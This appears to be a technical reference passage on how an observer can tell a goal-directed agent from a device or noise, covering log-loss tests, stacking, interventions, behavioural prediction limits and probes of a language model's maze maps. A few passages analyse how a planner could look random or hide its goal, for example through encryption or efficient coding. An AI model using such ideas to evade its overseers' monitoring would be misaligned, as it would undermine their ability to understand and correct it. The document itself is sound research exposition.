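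Neither experiment included device hypotheses. The rule "keep going the same way" easily predicts the path of a person walking straight back to the start. A low $\beta$ shows that the listed goals predict this walk little better than noise, but a simple table might predict it almost perfectly. In the agent-device test, an observer with both agent and device hypotheses would then call the walker a device.

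The missing goal can also produce the opposite mistake. A wrong goal may explain the behaviour fairly well, "thus confusing misspecification for slight noise", which Bobu and colleagues consider perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. The people who avoided the laptop by accident are an example. A longer list of candidate goals is more likely to contain one that fits by chance. Bobu and colleagues expect that a large and varied set of demonstrations would eventually expose the wrong goal, but a single demonstration can't. A fairly high $\beta$ is therefore weak evidence that the observer has found a capable planner's goal, especially if the planner has faced only one kind of situation.

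### Skilled behaviour that really is close to random

In the robot experiments, anyone who knew the aim could predict the behaviour. In other situations, a planner's best policy makes its actions hard to predict even for an observer who knows its aim.

Some games reward unpredictability. In ordinary matching pennies, the best strategy is to play heads and tails equally often with no pattern, so the noise hypothesis is true and no observer can predict better than it does. But this depends on the stakes being equal. When they are unequal, even optimal play can leave a pattern. Suppose the player who wants the coins to match wins 3 points for two heads and 1 point for two tails, at the other player's expense, and nothing changes hands when the coins differ. In equilibrium, both players show heads only a quarter of the time. An observer who predicts from the observed frequency of heads then loses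 0.56 nats per round, compared with 0.69 for guessing at even odds. After 100 rounds, the observer is ahead of the noise hypothesis by about 13 nats, minus a small loss from learning the frequency.

A capable planner can also look like noise when it communicates efficiently. *The Physical Limits of Communication*, by Lachmann, Newman and Moore, starts from Claude Shannon's result that a channel carries the most information when all messages are equally likely. A stream of such messages looks completely random to anyone who doesn't know the code. For example, suppose a triangle signals through its moves, and its four possible messages have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If each message has its own move, the moves are equally uneven, and an observer who knows the frequencies loses an average of 1.21 nats per move. But the triangle could instead encode the messages as the bit strings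 0, 10, 110 and 111 and send two bits with each move. It would then need an average of seven moves for every eight messages. The bits would be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the observer could no longer use uneven frequencies to predict the moves and would lose the full 1.39 nats per move.

Lachmann and colleagues extend the result to radio and light. For a fixed amount of energy, the most informative transmission has the same spectrum as the glow of a warm body. Any regularity that could reveal the message would mean that the encoding was not optimal. They call this a thought experiment because it sets an upper limit without showing how to reach it. The argument applies only to systems that try to send as much information as possible, so it does not imply that the moves of a planner trying to get somewhere should look random.

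Encryption, like a pseudorandom generator, can make behavior look random to observers with limited computing power. A triangle could encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key and use the results to choose its moves. An observer with the key could predict every move, but if the cipher is secure, an observer without the key couldn't do noticeably better than guessing.

Finzi and colleagues distinguish what such an observer can't predict from what it can learn. Among all programs that run within a time limit, they take the one that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$:

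$$P^*=\arg\min_P\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

The second term, evaluated at $P^*$, is the time-bounded entropy described earlier. The first is the length of the program, which they call *epiplexity*. It measures how much structure the observer can extract from the data. They prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator is nearly as unpredictable as noise, and that its epiplexity stays almost constant however long the output is, so the observer can learn almost nothing from it. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

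A bounded observer can't predict a chaotic system's exact state far ahead, but, unlike with a cipher, it can learn which states are common and which are rare. Finzi and colleagues also discuss AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned entirely from self-play. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both short, yet the trained network is large and contains a lot of structure. This suggests that skilled play is usually more like a chaotic system than a cipher, because much of it can be learned even when the exact next move is hard to predict.

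### When many steps are interchangeable

A planner may also look random because several actions serve its goal equally well. For instance, it might have ten errands to run and no reason to prefer any order. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a presentation on data from chess games, allows for such ties by counting both how often a player chose the engine's first-listed move and how often the player chose that move or one of equal value.

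But ties rarely make behaviour completely random. Suppose a triangle crosses an open 10-by-10 grid from the bottom left corner to the top right. Every shortest route has nine moves up and nine to the right, in any order, so there are 48,620 of them. An observer who considers them all equally likely loses $\ln 48{,}620$, or 10.8 nats, whichever one the triangle takes. An observer who guesses uniformly among the four actions at each of the 18 moves loses 25.0 nats. The first observer does better because the triangle never moves left or down. Its moves would be uniformly random only if all four actions were equally good at every step, and then nothing it did would affect its goal.

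This also limits how well a planner can hide its goal. A planner that always takes a shortest route cannot make the observer lose more than 10.8 nats, however it mixes among those routes. It has to take a longer route to be less predictable than that.

### Why planners usually leave some regularity

An observer who doesn't know the goal can still find patterns in efficient behaviour. A triangle on a shortest route through a fixed maze never goes straight back to the cell it has just left. The gridworld's device table conditions on the last move, so it can learn to rule out one action in four. Its long-run loss is then at most $\ln3$, or 1.10 nats per step, even if the other three actions look equally likely. In an illustrative run of 96 steps spread evenly over eight contexts, the table's total loss would already be about 8 nats lower than the noise model's on average, including the extra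 loss while it learns. The random walker in the 2018 paper had no such pattern for the table to learn. A planner that none of the gridworld's goal hypotheses predicts well is therefore much more likely to be labelled a device than to be indistinguishable from noise.

Goal hypotheses can exploit regularities in chess too. Stockfish searching to depth 1 matches 45 per cent of the depth-15 version's moves. With 30 legal moves and the same simple error model as before, it predicts those moves with a loss of 2.54 nats per move, compared with 3.40 for random guessing. After ten moves, the odds would favour even this very shallow goal hypothesis over noise by more than 5,000 to 1. Its match rate would have to fall to 1 in 30 for the two to tie.

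The last steps of a plan are often the easiest to predict, because even an observer who can look only two steps ahead will recognise a goal that is two steps away. An observer who assumes a single error rate for the whole plan loses most of this evidence. Suppose that a planner repeatedly carries out 40-step plans, and that the observer matches its moves only by chance until the last two steps of each plan, which the observer always gets right. The overall match rate is 0.2875, and a goal hypothesis with one error rate gains only 0.15 nats on noise per plan. It needs about 30 plans to offset the penalty for learning the error rate and picking one goal out of four. A hypothesis with a separate error rate for steps close to the goal gains 2.8 nats per plan, and on average overtakes noise during the second plan. In this example, the planner looks like noise for more than a thousand steps only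 because the observer assumes that errors are equally common at every step.

A capable planner's moves can be hard to predict even when the outcome is easy to predict. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that the creative unpredictability of intelligence is unlike the noise of a random number generator. A weak chess player can't guess a grandmaster's next move but can confidently predict that the grandmaster will win. A random player's moves are also hard to guess, but that player almost always loses. A commentary on AlphaGo published by the Future of Life Institute describes games that human players thought were even but AlphaGo went on to win.

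The agent-device test can't use this difference directly, because it scores only the probability of each action. An observer might be certain that the planner will win without knowing which move leads to the win. Knowing the outcome helps only if the observer can work out which moves would make it less likely and rule them out. For example, the goal "don't blunder" rules out the most obvious mistakes.

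## Can an observer tell that none of its hypotheses fits, and what can it do?

Because the posterior depends only on how the two sides compare, it can't reveal that both predict badly. To learn whether a hypothesis fits, the observer has to check it against something other than its rival. (Calculations below without a named source are this reference's own.)

### Checking a hypothesis against its own predictions

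An observer can check a probabilistic hypothesis by comparing its actual log loss with the loss expected if it were true. For example, a goal hypothesis might assume a fixed error rate of 0.1 in a world with four actions, one of which is best. If the hypothesis is true, its expected loss over 100 steps is 43.5 nats, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the system takes the best action on only 60 of those steps, the actual loss is 142.4 nats. That is ten standard deviations too high, so the hypothesis is wrong even if it fits far better than every alternative.

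The gridworld observer gets no such warning, because it learns the error rate from the same behaviour. Once it settles on an error rate of 0.4, the hypothesis implies a loss of 1.112 nats per step, which exactly matches the observer's actual loss. A device table fitted to the observed frequencies also passes the check automatically.

The check works again if the observer learns the error rate in one place and tests it in another. The planner described earlier always takes the observer's best action in corridors but does so on only one in five junction steps. In a maze with few junctions, the observer learns an error rate of 0.08, which implies a loss of 0.367 nats per step. In a maze where half the steps are at junctions, the same hypothesis has a loss of 1.50 nats per step.

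Misses can also have a pattern that no error rate explains. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, a miss is equally likely to be any of the other three actions. Suppose a planner misses ten times in one state and takes the same action every time. Each of the nine misses after the first had a one-in-three chance of matching it, so the probability that all ten match is $(1/3)^9$, or about 1 in 20,000, whatever the error rate.

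The timing of misses gives a similar test, since the rule makes every arrangement of a given number of misses equally likely. If a planner misses 40 times in 100 steps, the probability under the rule that all 40 fall on the 50 junction steps is less than one in a billion billion.

Device tables can fail in the same way. In an earlier example, a triangle met one context in ten cells and repeated the same move every time it returned to a given cell. After five visits to each cell, the table holds 35 moves to the right and 5 in each other direction, and under the table, their order is random. If it were, the chance that every cell would get the same move on all five visits would be about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

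Statisticians use a general version of these tests, the *posterior predictive check*. The observer draws a hypothesis from its posterior, simulates an action at each step of the recorded history, and computes a statistic, such as the longest run of misses. It repeats this thousands of times and checks where the statistic for the real actions falls among the simulated ones.

Such checks find only the patterns the observer looks for, and checking for more patterns raises the chance of a false alarm. If the observer tests 50 states for repeated misses, that chance rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 400. With enough data, any simplified model will also fail some test, perhaps because of a harmless quirk like a slight preference for turning left. The useful measure is how much a repair would reduce log loss. In the earlier example, using separate error rates for corridors and junctions reduced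 the loss from 1.112 to 0.690 nats per step, which made the repair worthwhile.

A failed check doesn't show whether the observer has the wrong goal, the wrong map or too shallow a search, and neither does the low $\beta$ that robots use as an alarm.

Jewson reviews another kind of check, *sensitivity analysis*, in which one repeats the analysis with slightly different models to see whether the conclusion changes. The verdict on the circling triangle would fail this check, because removing the last action from the contexts changed it from near-certainty of "device" to a 59 per cent probability of "agent".

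### Adding "none of the above"

A Bayesian might prefer to give the doubt a posterior probability by adding a third hypothesis, "something else". In a debate published in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints, the statistician G. A. Barnard pointed out that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and argued that nobody can complete it. Adding "something else" completes the list only in name, because Bayes' rule needs the probability of the observed actions under each hypothesis, and "something else" doesn't specify one.

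The observer could use the noise hypothesis in place of the catch-all. That would have helped with the random walker, but the noise hypothesis can never beat the best device table in the long run.

Another idea is to fix a loss, say 0.8 nats per step, and answer "neither" whenever the agent side and the device side both do worse. This amounts to adding a hypothesis that gives probability 0.45 to whichever action occurs. With four possible actions, those probabilities add up to 1.8 rather than 1, so no policy behaves that way. The threshold may be useful as a warning, but it is the observer's choice, and the result is not a posterior.

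Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, accept that the catch-all is vague and represent it by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, they split it off from the catch-all. Using a set makes the answer less definite. Take the earlier case in which the observed actions had a probability of $10^{-60}$ under "agent" and $10^{-63}$ under "device", and add a catch-all with a prior of 1 per cent. If the probability of those actions under the catch-all could be anything from 0 to 1, the posterior for "agent" could be anything from practically zero to 0.999, while the odds of agent against device stay at 1,000 to 1.

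Wenmackers and Romeijn's *open-minded Bayesianism* suits an observer that keeps discovering hypotheses it had overlooked, such as "the goal can change" in the goal-switching run. However, *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the original proposal loses the guarantee that the observer's predictions will eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis once someone has proposed it. Convergence can fail if the observer keeps adding false hypotheses without end, each tailored to the data so far, much like the lucky rules in Grünwald and Langford's construction. The paper's remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for explaining old data. The observer treats it as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the observer did, then adjusts its weight only according to how well it predicts new data.

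This caution would disadvantage an observer of a capable planner. If the observer finally realises that the triangle knows about a gap in the wall, the hundred puzzling moves that led to the idea no longer count as evidence for it.

### Combining hypotheses that are all wrong

If the observer mainly wants good predictions, it doesn't have to choose a single hypothesis. *Stacking* gives each model a weight and chooses the weights so that the combined prediction does as well as possible. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extend the method from single best guesses to whole probability distributions. They predict each data point from models fitted to the others, so that a model gets no credit for memorising. For a trajectory, the observer can predict each action from the earlier ones. If $g_t$ and $d_t$ are the probabilities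 that the goal side and the device side gave to the action at step $t$, stacking chooses the weight $w$ that maximises

$$\sum_t \ln\big(w\,g_t+(1-w)\,d_t\big).$$

Bayes' rule averages the probabilities of whole trajectories, which assumes that one side is right from beginning to end. Stacking instead averages the probabilities at each step, so it can use both sides throughout.

In one of their examples, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models have the same standard deviation, and their means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging eventually puts all its weight on the model with mean 3, which is the closest. Stacking keeps combining several models. No combination matches the true distribution exactly, but giving 0.6 of the weight to mean 3 and 0.4 to mean 4 reduces the KL divergence to about 0.011 nats, from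 0.080 for the mean 3 model alone.

To illustrate stacking, suppose that on 40 per cent of steps the goal hypothesis gives the planner's action a probability of 0.9 and the device hypothesis gives it 0.3, and that these probabilities are swapped on the other 60 per cent. The average loss is 0.765 nats per step for the goal hypothesis and 0.545 for the device hypothesis, so after 100 steps Bayes' rule favours "device" by more than 3 billion to 1. Stacking gives the goal hypothesis a weight of 0.3 and the device hypothesis 0.7, and the combination's average loss is only 0.491.

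Unlike the posterior, the weight of 0.3 shows that the goal side contributes something the device side lacks. It is not the probability that the system is an agent, or the share of steps on which the goal predicts better. An observer who insists on a label still has to decide what to call a system that neither description covers alone.

Stacking has another advantage when the two sides contain very different numbers of hypotheses. Yao and colleagues point out that adding a copy of a model doubles its prior weight under Bayesian averaging but in theory leaves the stacked prediction unchanged. But the stacking weights can be unstable in small samples. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than five data points per parameter. By that standard, a device table with 72 parameters would need 360 steps, several times more than any of the published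 gridworld runs had.

Stacking also has weaker theoretical support in M-open problems, the case that matters here. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that with enough data, stacking approaches the best Bayesian choice in M-complete problems. The proof doesn't extend to M-open problems, where the true distribution isn't available to define convergence.

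### Predicting the result instead of the moves

*Vingean agency*, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is agency as seen by an observer who can predict an agent's success but not its actions, as a weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win but not the moves. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He expects her actions to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of, but he can't predict which actions she will take.

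Bob has little reason to keep a separate model of Alice's beliefs, because his own beliefs are his best estimate of hers. If she wants cheese and turns left, he should conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. The gridworld observer instead treats its own map as correct, so it would record the turn as a mistake.

Vingean agency disappears if Bob can work out everything Alice will do, because he then no longer needs her goal to predict her. The same system can therefore look like an agent to an observer with little computing power but not to one with plenty. Definitions of agency that account for the computation needed for prediction make this dependence explicit. Under these definitions, Alice's beliefs are also more useful to Bob than the simple picture suggests, because even a much more intelligent system may lack evidence that he has seen.

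An observer can turn this idea into a hypothesis that competes on log loss. In an episode of $T$ steps with four actions, the noise hypothesis gives each of the $4^T$ possible sequences the same probability. Let $f$ be the fraction of sequences that reach the goal. An *outcome hypothesis* spreads its probability evenly over those sequences alone, so each gets $1/(f\,4^T)$. Whenever the system succeeds, the outcome hypothesis beats noise by

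$$\ln\frac{1/(f\,4^T)}{1/4^T}=\ln\frac1f .$$

If one in a million random sequences succeeds, the gain is 13.8 nats per episode, however long the episode is. The observer doesn't need to know which route the planner will take or why.

As stated, a single failure would refute the hypothesis, so the observer should also learn how often the system succeeds. For a success rate of $s$, the average gain per episode becomes

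$$s\ln\frac{s}{f}+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-f}.$$

A planner that succeeds only half the time still gives the outcome hypothesis a lead of 6.2 nats per episode.

The goal has to be on the list in advance, because any sequence's final state could be called its goal afterwards. A random walker may well finish in a state that only one sequence in a million reaches. If the observer starts with a million such goals, all equally likely, picking out the right one carries a penalty of 13.8 nats, which cancels the gain from the first episode. If the system returns to the same state in the next episode, the observer gains the full 13.8 nats.

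Beating noise isn't enough for a verdict of "agent", because a device hypothesis can beat noise too. In the earlier worked example, the device table gained 0.446 nats per step over noise, so its lead passes 13.8 nats after 31 steps. The outcome hypothesis does well when success is rare and episodes are short. In a long episode, it assigns most of its probability to roundabout routes that no sensible planner would take.

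The observer can combine the table with the goal by starting from the table's probabilities, removing the sequences that fail to reach the goal, and rescaling the rest. If a system following the table would reach the goal once in 1,000 episodes, the combination gives each successful episode a log-probability 6.9 nats higher than the table alone does. This difference measures what the goal adds to a purely reactive description.

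The observer needs to know $f$ to use any of this, and can estimate it by simulating random behaviour. If 10 million simulated episodes produce no success, $f$ is probably below 3 in 10 million, which would make the gain per success at least 15 nats. The simulation takes a lot of computing but very little planning ability, so outcome hypotheses suit an observer that is weaker than the planner. The observer also needs a good enough model of the environment, including any opponents, to tell which sequences would succeed.

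### Changing what actions do

Everything so far relies on watching the system. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that watching can't separate an agent from something that does the right thing by accident. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

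They criticize the 2018 test for considering only what a system actually does, which means it may count the rock as an agent. They also argue that when the system makes only a simple choice, such as left or right, the description of its policy is already so short that stating a goal instead can't make it shorter.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse with a fixed habit of going right will both go right, so log loss cannot distinguish them. The experimenter then lowers the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1 and repeats the trial until the mouse has had time to learn. The mouse that wants cheese switches to the left. It should also switch if the cheese stays on the right but the ice becomes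 so slippery that the mouse usually slips the other way. The mouse with the habit doesn't change in either case.

In the full method, the experimenter makes many such changes and records which parts of the system respond to which changes in the world. The experimenter can distinguish a means from an end by breaking the link between them. For the robot that takes parcels to a depot, this would mean changing the setup so that deliveries no longer depend on the depot. If the robot then stops responding to changes at the depot, the depot was only a means.

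For a capable planner, this has an advantage over passive prediction because the observer only has to notice that the policy changed, not work out the best new policy.

The planner must know about the change, which makes the test hard to interpret, because a reactive table also acts differently when it receives different inputs. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes on one occasion, from *mechanisms*, such as the rule it uses to decide where to go. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing defines what counts as a mechanism. One can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent in only one of the two versions. They also consider the method a theoretical algorithm that nobody could apply in practice.

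Kenton and colleagues note that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out the system's actual goal, the method labels that goal's immediate causes as the goal instead. An observer whose model omits the final goal could therefore still mistake the depot for it.

The definition also draws the boundary between agents and devices differently from the 2018 test. A thermostat by itself isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but the thermostat together with its designers is. A trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent either. AlphaGo's policy network, which the 2018 test classifies as an agent, would therefore no longer count as one, while a planner that searches again with an updated model of the world still would.

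### How far behaviour can be extrapolated

Detecting that a planner adapts is easier than predicting how it will adapt. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on such predictions that do not depend on the observer's planning ability. They assume that the system always takes the action that is best according to its internal model of the world, that this model correctly predicts the effect of every action in the original environment, and that the observer knows the system's goal and has seen all the relevant data. They ask whether the observer can rule out any action after the environment changes.

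In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and the patient's blood pressure also affects recovery. Blood pressure takes one of two values, and 40 per cent of patients naturally have the value labelled 1. Half of these patients recover with treatment 0, and all recover with treatment 1. The AI now has to treat people who take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to 1.

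Treatment 1 looks better, but the data don't show how the other 60 per cent of patients would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues build two models that match all the observations. In one, the AI expects 80 per cent of patients to recover with treatment 1 and 20 per cent with treatment 0. In the other, it expects 40 per cent to recover with treatment 1 and 80 per cent with treatment 0. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so it can't predict which treatment the AI will choose.

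The arithmetic is simple. Among all patients, those with a natural value of 1 give treatment 1 a lead of 0.2. The remaining 60 per cent could shift this by up to 0.6 in either direction, so in the AI's model the lead may lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8. For a change that sets a variable to the value $z$, with a recovery $Y$ of either 0 or 1 and no other information about the patient, their first theorem says that the observer can rule out action $d^*$ exactly when some other action $d$ satisfies

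$$P_d(z,Y{=}1)-P_{d^*}(z,Y{=}1)\;>\;1-P_{d^*}(z).$$

The observed lead must exceed the share of unseen cases, so predictions are safest when the new situation was already common in the old data.

Another theorem shows that if the observer knows only that some part of the environment has changed, and not how, it can't rule out any action. Data from several environments can narrow the range of possible actions. This is a reason to run experiments, particularly ones that vary what will differ later.

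These assumptions make the observer's task easier. Bellot and colleagues find that the ranges widen when the system's model is only roughly right, and that they have no limits when its real goal could be unrelated to the one the observer measures. An observer watching a capable planner usually has both problems.

### Looking inside the system

The other way to find out which model a system has learned is to examine its internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does this for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. GPT-OSS-20B received each maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floor to dense walls. The language model attempted ten mazes for each combination of size and wall density, ten times each.

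The model made a smaller share of optimal moves as the mazes became larger and denser. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small neural network that uses the language model's internal activity to predict what is in each square. It was right for about 70 per cent of squares. Its predictions formed a blurry map of each maze, but these decoded maps placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded one.

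This is direct evidence on a question the match rate can't settle. If a system makes a move that is wrong in the real maze but right on its own map, the observer may be wrong about what the system knows but right about its goal.

These figures need careful interpretation. The real maze accounted for about 87 per cent of the moves, more than the decoded map did, perhaps because the researchers reduced each blurry map to a single best guess. In open mazes, where two moves are often equally good, a slightly misplaced goal can also make a wrong move look right by chance. Consistent with this, the decoded maps explained the highest share of mistakes in fairly open mazes, 88.4 per cent, and only 37.4 per cent in the densest.

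A second probe looked for plans by trying to read the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It got all of the first five moves right in at most 7.3 per cent of cases. The figure for guessing would be 0.1 per cent, but that is a weak comparison because efficient routes often run straight.

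The researchers could read a map from the model's activity, but that doesn't prove that the model uses it. When they edited the activity to move the agent or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once.

The language model also planned worse than the search algorithm that judged it, so the study did not test a capable planner. Researchers can train a probe to recognise only what they can label. They could label walls and goals because they had built the mazes. If a planner relies on something the observer has never thought of, the observer has no labels for training a probe to find it.

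### Asking for consistency instead of prediction

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* uses internal evidence in a stricter way. (A *POMDP*, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the system can't see the full state of the world.) The observer assigns a belief to each internal state of the system, then checks that the belief changes as Bayes' rule requires whenever new input changes the state, and that the action in each state is the best one given the belief and the goal. The beliefs don't have to be true, so a planner with an unusual map can pass as easily as one with the observer's map. But the observer has to know the system's internal workings completely, and the definition excludes systems that update their beliefs only approximately.

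McGregor and colleagues require consistency only in outward behaviour. They treat a goal as an event that the system wants to happen at least once, and they call a combination of goal and beliefs permissible if the system's policy is optimal for it. They prove that a permissible combination stays permissible over time if the observer updates the beliefs in a particular way that sometimes looks irrational.

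In one example, a system succeeds on the first step and enters room X, or fails and enters room Y, and it can't tell the rooms apart. On the next step, action A succeeds in room X and action B succeeds in room Y. Even if the system is in room X nine times out of ten, it should take action B, because in room X it has already succeeded and its next move doesn't matter. An observer who inferred the system's beliefs from this choice would conclude that it was sure of being in room Y.

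The approach doesn't favour a goal for making prediction easy, so it avoids some of the errors in earlier sections. If a planner acts optimally given its beliefs, its true goal is always among the permissible ones, however far ahead the planner looks. But many other combinations of goals and beliefs are also permissible. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the way to rank them is through *bounded rationality*, which only requires a policy to be the best among those that a system with limited resources could follow.

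This approach also assumes that the observer knows what the system would do in every situation, but someone watching a planner sees only a few trajectories. Even an observer that knew the whole policy would have to check that it was optimal, which it can't do if it can't work out the best moves itself.
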